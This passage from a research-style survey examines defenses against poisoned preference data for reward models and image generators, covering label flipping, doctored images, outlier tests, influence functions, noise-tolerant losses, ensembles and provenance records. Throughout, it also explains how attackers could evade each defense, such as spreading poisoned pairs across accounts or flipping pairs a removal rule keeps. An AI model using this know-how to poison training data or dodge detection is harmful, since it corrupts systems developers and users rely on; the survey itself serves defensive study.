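Spreading the work among annotators is sound advice, but majority voting can increase attackers' influence. Suppose four of every 70 annotators always vote for glasses and the others have no preference. Glasses then win 52.9% of the time with one vote per pair, 54.3% with a majority of three votes, and about 57% with a majority of nine. The share rises because majority voting magnifies any tilt when the honest votes split evenly. A majority of three reduces the attackers' influence only if at least about 79% of honest annotators favor the same output.

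Extra votes and test questions don't help against doctored images, because annotators label these images honestly. In the study by Duan and colleagues, annotators chose the doctored image in 91.67% of pairs. At that rate, relabeling 900 poisoned pairs would confirm the original label for about 825 of them.

### Looking for pairs that stand out

Outlier tests flag pairs that look statistically unusual. Duan and colleagues ran six of them on their doctored pairs, using held-out clean pairs to set the thresholds. They tried three methods:

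- Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pair's features lie from the average of the clean data, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.
- Isolation Forest splits the data at random over and over, and flags points that few splits are enough to separate from the rest.
- The reward tests use a reward model trained on clean pairs, and flag a pair if the chosen image scores unusually low, either by itself or relative to the rejected image.

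The table's third column shows how often a poisoned pair looked more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Applied to | Poisoned pair more suspicious | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Chosen image | 81% | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Difference between images | 53% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
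| Isolation Forest | Chosen image | 42% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation Forest | Difference between images | 39% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Reward | Chosen image | 66% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward | Difference between images | 67% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Applied to 45,000 clean pairs and 900 poisoned ones, the best of these tests would give the following results:

| | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs flagged | 450 | 2,250 |
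| Poisoned pairs flagged | 58 | 214 |
| Poisoned share of the flagged pairs | 11% | 9% |
| Poisoned pairs missed | 842 | 686 |
| Poisoned share after deleting the flagged pairs | 1.9% | 1.6% |

False alarms are a smaller problem than missed poisoned pairs, since a developer could delete everything the test flags and lose only 5% of the clean data. But that would only reduce the poisoned share from 2% to 1.6%. When Duan and colleagues varied the share of openly labeled strawberry pairs, the gap in scores between images with and without strawberries was already at its widest at 1.5%. Having people review the flagged pairs would leave more poisoned pairs in the data, because reviewers would approve most of them.

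Even the 23.8% may be too high. The poisoned images came from one generator, Flux.1, and the clean ones from 18 others, so the test may have partly detected the generator rather than the poisoning. An attacker could avoid that by using the same generators as the rest of the dataset.

Outlier tests did little better against label flipping. Wu and colleagues tried a spectral test, which looks for pairs that lie far out along the main directions in which the data varies. They also trained a reward model, removed the highest-loss pairs, and retrained it. They removed 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped. Neither method had much effect in most of the robot experiments. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack still succeeded nearly every time with only 0.3% of the labels flipped.

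This probably happens because the flipped labels agree with one another. If an attacker flips the labels on most near-copies of an answer, the reward model learns the false preference, so the flipped pairs have a low loss. The few unflipped pairs that contradict them have a high loss, and the test removes those instead.

### Tracing a preference to single pairs

Influence functions estimate how a reward model would change if one training pair counted slightly more. The developer first collects a small set of trusted pairs, then calculates for each training pair:

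influence = −(gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the training pair)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how the rest of the data limits changes to the model's parameters. A positive value means the training pair makes the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores can detect corrupted labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, and used trusted pairs in which the better answer was short. A flipped pair had a more harmful influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor answers that flatter or agree with the user, and the figure was 71%. For outlier tests,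 the figure was about 60%.

The method also found errors in the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs it scored as most harmful to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They judged 38 of the 100 high-scoring pairs to be correctly labeled, so deleting every pair with a high score would discard a lot of good data.

The calculation took about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, and 50 trusted pairs were enough. But the trusted pairs must resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

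The developer must also know what to look for. Trusted pairs in which the shorter answer is better would expose a preference for long answers, but not a preference for glasses.

Even with the right trusted pairs, influence scores don't identify which labels the attacker flipped. In the earlier example, ten flipped labels raised glasses from 50 wins to 60. If the pairs differ only in glasses, all 60 wins push the bonus up equally, so the 50 honest ones get the same score as the ten flipped ones. Reversing any ten of the 60 removes the bonus, so the repair doesn't depend on finding the flipped labels.

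Influence functions might also work on doctored images, because they depend on what the reward model learns from a pair rather than on how the pair looks. If the trusted pairs show old people with and without glasses, a doctored pair should get a high score. But Min and colleagues tested the method only on text, and not against an attack designed to escape detection.

### Describing a dataset in words

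Several recent methods look for preferences in a dataset without requiring a prior guess about what they are. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert the numbers representing a text into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can describe, such as using headers. The method lists which features differ between the paired responses in a dataset, and which ones annotators prefer.

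*What's In My Human Feedback?* found that in each of seven datasets, a small number of human-readable features account for most of what can be predicted about people's choices. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts captured much of the signal in each of six datasets.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles and shows that the list can reveal annotators' biases. *SAFER* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the reward model to find the pairs that most affect its judgments about safety. A developer can use the result to clean the data, but an attacker could use it to choose which pairs to corrupt.

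These summaries suit a broad skew, such as a general preference for glasses. They will probably miss a triggered attack, because 2% of the pairs contribute little to the overall signal. A narrower search might find it by checking each combination of prompt type and feature, which means a million combinations for 1,000 of each. Suppose 30 pairs about old people each have one option with glasses and one without, and the option with glasses wins every time. The odds of that happening by chance are about one in a billion. So even a small group of planted pairs could stand out if few honest pairs contradict them. Someone would still have to separate the planted pairs from the many sincere preferences that the search would also find.

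Doctored images complicate detection, because a description of what people can see in them would not mention glasses, while one based on the attacked encoder's features might. A developer could therefore describe each image with two unrelated networks and inspect the images on which they disagree. Duan and colleagues did not do this in any of their six tests.

### Testing the finished reward model

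Once the reward model is trained, a developer can test it on pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. This takes little work if the developer knows both the attribute and the kind of prompt. The poisoned reward models of Duan and colleagues favored glasses on old people in about 90% of test pairs. At that rate, a model would choose glasses in about 18 of 20 pairs, while a model with no preference would choose them in 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

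Searching for an unknown trigger is much harder. Testing 200 attributes under 1,000 kinds of prompts, with 20 pairs each, would take eight million images. Chance would produce about 4,000 false alarms, which the developer would have to retest. If the trigger is a secret word, the prompts might not include it.

Some attributes are also hard to edit cleanly. Besides skin tone, Xu tried to test body width by stretching and narrowing the torso, but concluded that the edits left distortions that could themselves affect the score. Editing can still be worth the trouble, because when Xu compared separate synthetic pictures of people with different skin tones, the results were too noisy to show an effect in either direction.

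Another approach is to train a second reward model on data from a different source and look for prompts on which the two disagree. For the glasses attack, the difference would be large, since clean reward models were close to neutral. But the overall rate of disagreement is weak evidence of corruption, because two reward models that are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes disagree on 42% of pairs anyway.

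The developer therefore has to compare the two models separately for each kind of prompt, and some kinds are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions a traffic accident, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has a 14% chance of containing none. The comparison also can't reveal a preference that both models share because they started from the same network or learned from the same open dataset.

### Filtering what the generator draws

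Duan and colleagues also tested two filters that block unsafe images, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, on 256 images per attack from the poisoned generators. Of the 256 images for "traffic accident", 159 (62%) contained blood. Q16 blocked 149 of these, so only 4% of the 256 images showed blood and got through. But it also blocked 43 images without blood, and users would have received only a quarter of the 256. The Safety Checker blocked just eight images with blood.

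For the other five attacks, neither filter reduced the share by more than 2.73 percentage points. This is the correct behavior, because black skin, baldness, strawberries, anime cats and eyeglasses are not unsafe, and blocking pictures of Black women would be a worse problem than the attack.

An attack like this is visible only across many images. One picture of a Black woman for "attractive lady" is unremarkable, but a rise from 2% to 88% of the pictures for that prompt is obvious. A developer could count common attributes in the images that users generate and compare the counts with those from the previous version of the model. This would catch everyday triggers without anyone having to guess them, but it wouldn't catch a secret trigger word until somebody used it.

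Removing the attribute after discovering an attack also has drawbacks. Duan and colleagues point out that methods for erasing a concept from a generator require someone to name the concept and may lower image quality.

### Why noise-tolerant training can backfire

A developer who can't find the bad pairs may try to make training less sensitive to them. Many such methods assume that the errors are random, which is a poor assumption when an attacker has chosen them.

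Random label flips pull every win rate toward 50%. If glasses win 60% of pairs and 30% of all labels are flipped at random, their win rate falls to 54%. An attacker's flips instead push one win rate in the direction the attacker wants.

One noise-tolerant loss reverses the random shrinkage:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the assumed share of random flips. In the glasses example, this is the same as replacing the observed win rate with:

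corrected win rate = (observed win rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.3, the formula corrects an observed win rate of 54% back to 60%. But suppose the honest win rate is 50% and an attacker flips 30 of 100 labels toward glasses. The observed rate is then 80%, and the corrected rate is an impossible 125%. The loss can fall without limit as the bonus grows, so the correction makes the attack stronger.

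Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, found the same pattern when they trained log-linear generators with DPO on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels flipped. They flipped labels at random, flipped those that would shift the gradient the most, or used their earlier targeted attack. The table shows the KL divergence between each generator and one trained with plain DPO on clean labels, computed over 100 candidate answers per prompt (lower is better).

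| Training method | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-tolerant loss | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Lower weight for pairs with high loss | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original generator | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removing the 30% of pairs with the largest possible effect | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
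| Removal and penalty together | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The noise-tolerant loss was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Giving less weight to pairs with a high loss failed for the same reason as removing them. Once the generator has learned the attacker's preference, the honest pairs are the ones with a high loss.

WDPO, a method designed for data whose makeup changes over time or between groups, did best against the targeted flips, with a distance of 0.103. But its distance was about 0.10 in every setting, including 0.096 on clean labels. WDPO adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator, so it may resist bad labels partly by learning less from all labels.

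Wu and colleagues had some success with ALIBI, which adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically, so that no single label has much effect. With 10% of the labels flipped in the Amazon reviews, it reduced the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It had no effect on attacks in the language-model data, even with only 0.3% of the labels flipped.

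Duan and colleagues expect regularization to weaken the false preference learned from doctored images, because it limits how strongly any feature can affect a reward model's score. They don't expect it to reverse the preference, so reinforcement learning could still amplify it. They did not test this.

### Guarantees for a limited number of flips

Yang and colleagues designed the removal method in the table to come with a guarantee. The largest possible effect of flipping a pair depends only on how much its two answers differ, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are honest. The developer assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K of the N labels, and removes the K pairs with the largest possible effects. The remaining damage then has a limit:

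shift in the gradient ≤ bias from removing the pairs + K × largest effect among the remaining pairs / (N − K)

This guarantee holds for any choice of K flips, so it covers an attacker who knows about the defense. Few of these methods cover such an attacker, but the guarantee is weaker than it seems.

Calculating the first term exactly requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues give a version that doesn't need them, but it is never tighter than the limit for plain DPO, which is the sum of the K largest effects divided by N. So the theorem gives a limit on the damage but doesn't prove that removing pairs reduces it.

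In the experiment, removal worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the method removes. Against targeted flips, it did slightly worse than plain DPO. Only 42% of those flips were among the removed pairs, so about 25% of the remaining labels were flipped. An attacker who knew the removal rule could flip only pairs that the method keeps.

The developer also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if it is too high, the developer discards good data. Removing 30% of a clean dataset produced a generator that differed by 0.018 from the one trained on all the data.

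The penalty has a larger side effect. With no attack, it moved the generator 0.069 away from the one trained without a penalty. On three datasets, removal combined with the penalty beat plain DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped. With fewer flips, the defense could do more harm than the attack, and most attacks in the literature corrupt 5% of the data or less. The guarantee also assumes fixed features, and Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for small neural networks.

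### Training several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that vote on which output is better. If a developer splits the data into five parts and trains one reward model on each, corrupting two parts can't change the result of a vote that would otherwise be unanimous, because the three clean models still form a majority.

However, this works only if the poison stays in a few parts. If the developer divides the pairs at random, the 900 poisoned pairs will be spread across all five, and each reward model will learn from data with about the same poisoned share as before. The developer would need at least 1,801 parts to guarantee a clean majority wherever the 900 pairs landed. Each reward model would then learn from only about 25 of the 45,900 pairs.

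Splitting the data by source makes more sense, because if each vendor's pairs go to a different reward model, a dishonest vendor can corrupt only one of them. But each model then learns from less data, and the vendors' datasets may differ for innocent reasons. An attacker could also respond by selling through several vendors. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested an ensemble. *SAFER* notes that most studies of poisoned preferences focus on demonstrating attacks rather than finding or correcting them.

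### Optimizing the reward less

A developer can also accept that the reward model has flaws and optimize against it less, with a stronger KL penalty (a larger β), fewer training steps, or fewer candidates in best-of-n selection. This limits the effect of any false preference, whatever caused it.

Suppose a sharp image scores 2 points more than a blurry one, and glasses have a false bonus of 0.41 points. With β at 0.5, the ideal generator multiplies the odds of a sharp image by 55 and the odds of glasses by only 2.25. If it started with glasses in half its portraits, it would draw them in 69%, compared with 98% when β is 0.1. The higher β therefore removes much of the bias while keeping most of the improvement in sharpness.

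This works because the false bonus is small. But if an attacker's pairs make glasses win 90% of the time, the bonus is 2.2 points, and any setting that allows sharper images also allows glasses.

The penalty in the DPO experiment is the most direct test of this approach, though it penalizes changes to the generator's weights rather than using β. It cut the distance caused by targeted flips from 0.289 to 0.130. But Yang and colleagues used the same flips against every defense and did not adapt them to the penalty. Rando and Tramèr found that an attack needs less data when training lasts longer, which also suggests that training less helps.

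### Rebalancing the pairs

If a developer knows which attribute is affected, changing the data is more precise. When glasses win 60 pairs and lose 40, the developer can give each win two-thirds of the weight of a loss, or add 20 pairs in which glasses lose. Either change removes the bonus for glasses if the pairs differ in nothing else. The developer can also apply this idea after training, by using counter-biased reward models, correcting for attractiveness, or removing a direction inside a text reward model.

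Min and colleagues come closest to testing this. They reversed the labels on the pairs with the most harmful influence and retrained the reward model. Reversing only a few labels made the model more accurate on the trusted pairs. This was an easy test, because they had used the same trusted pairs to choose which labels to reverse.

Adding pairs might also work against doctored images. The reward model has learned to reward the features of glasses, and a genuine picture of a man with glasses has nearly the same features as a doctored one. So 900 new pairs in which old people with glasses lose should roughly cancel 900 poisoned ones. Reweighting the existing pairs would not work, because anyone sorting them by eye would record the doctored images as having no glasses.

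Rebalancing also erases honest preferences. If most people really prefer glasses on old men, a balanced dataset will hide that preference, and the developer has to decide whether to allow this. An attacker can also avoid rebalancing by switching to an attribute that nobody has thought to balance.

### Recording where pairs come from

Provenance records, which show who supplied each prompt, output and label, can make a weak test much stronger. The best outlier test caught only 6.4% of doctored pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But if one uploader supplied all 900 doctored pairs, the test would flag about 58 of them, compared with about nine for an honest uploader who supplied as many. Chance would normally change the honest uploader's count by only about three, so the dishonest one would stand out clearly, and the developer could remove all 900 pairs instead of only the 58 flagged. An honest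 uploader who used an unusual generator might also stand out, so the developer would need to investigate before blaming anyone.

An attacker could get around this by spreading the pairs over 100 accounts. Each would then have nine poisoned pairs, and the test would flag fewer than one of them on average. To recover the pattern, the developer would have to link the accounts, perhaps through payment details or login times, which means collecting more personal data about annotators.

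Checksums, short codes that change whenever a file changes, can show that nobody has altered a dataset since its release. They can't show that the uploader was honest or what a training platform does with the file after receiving it.
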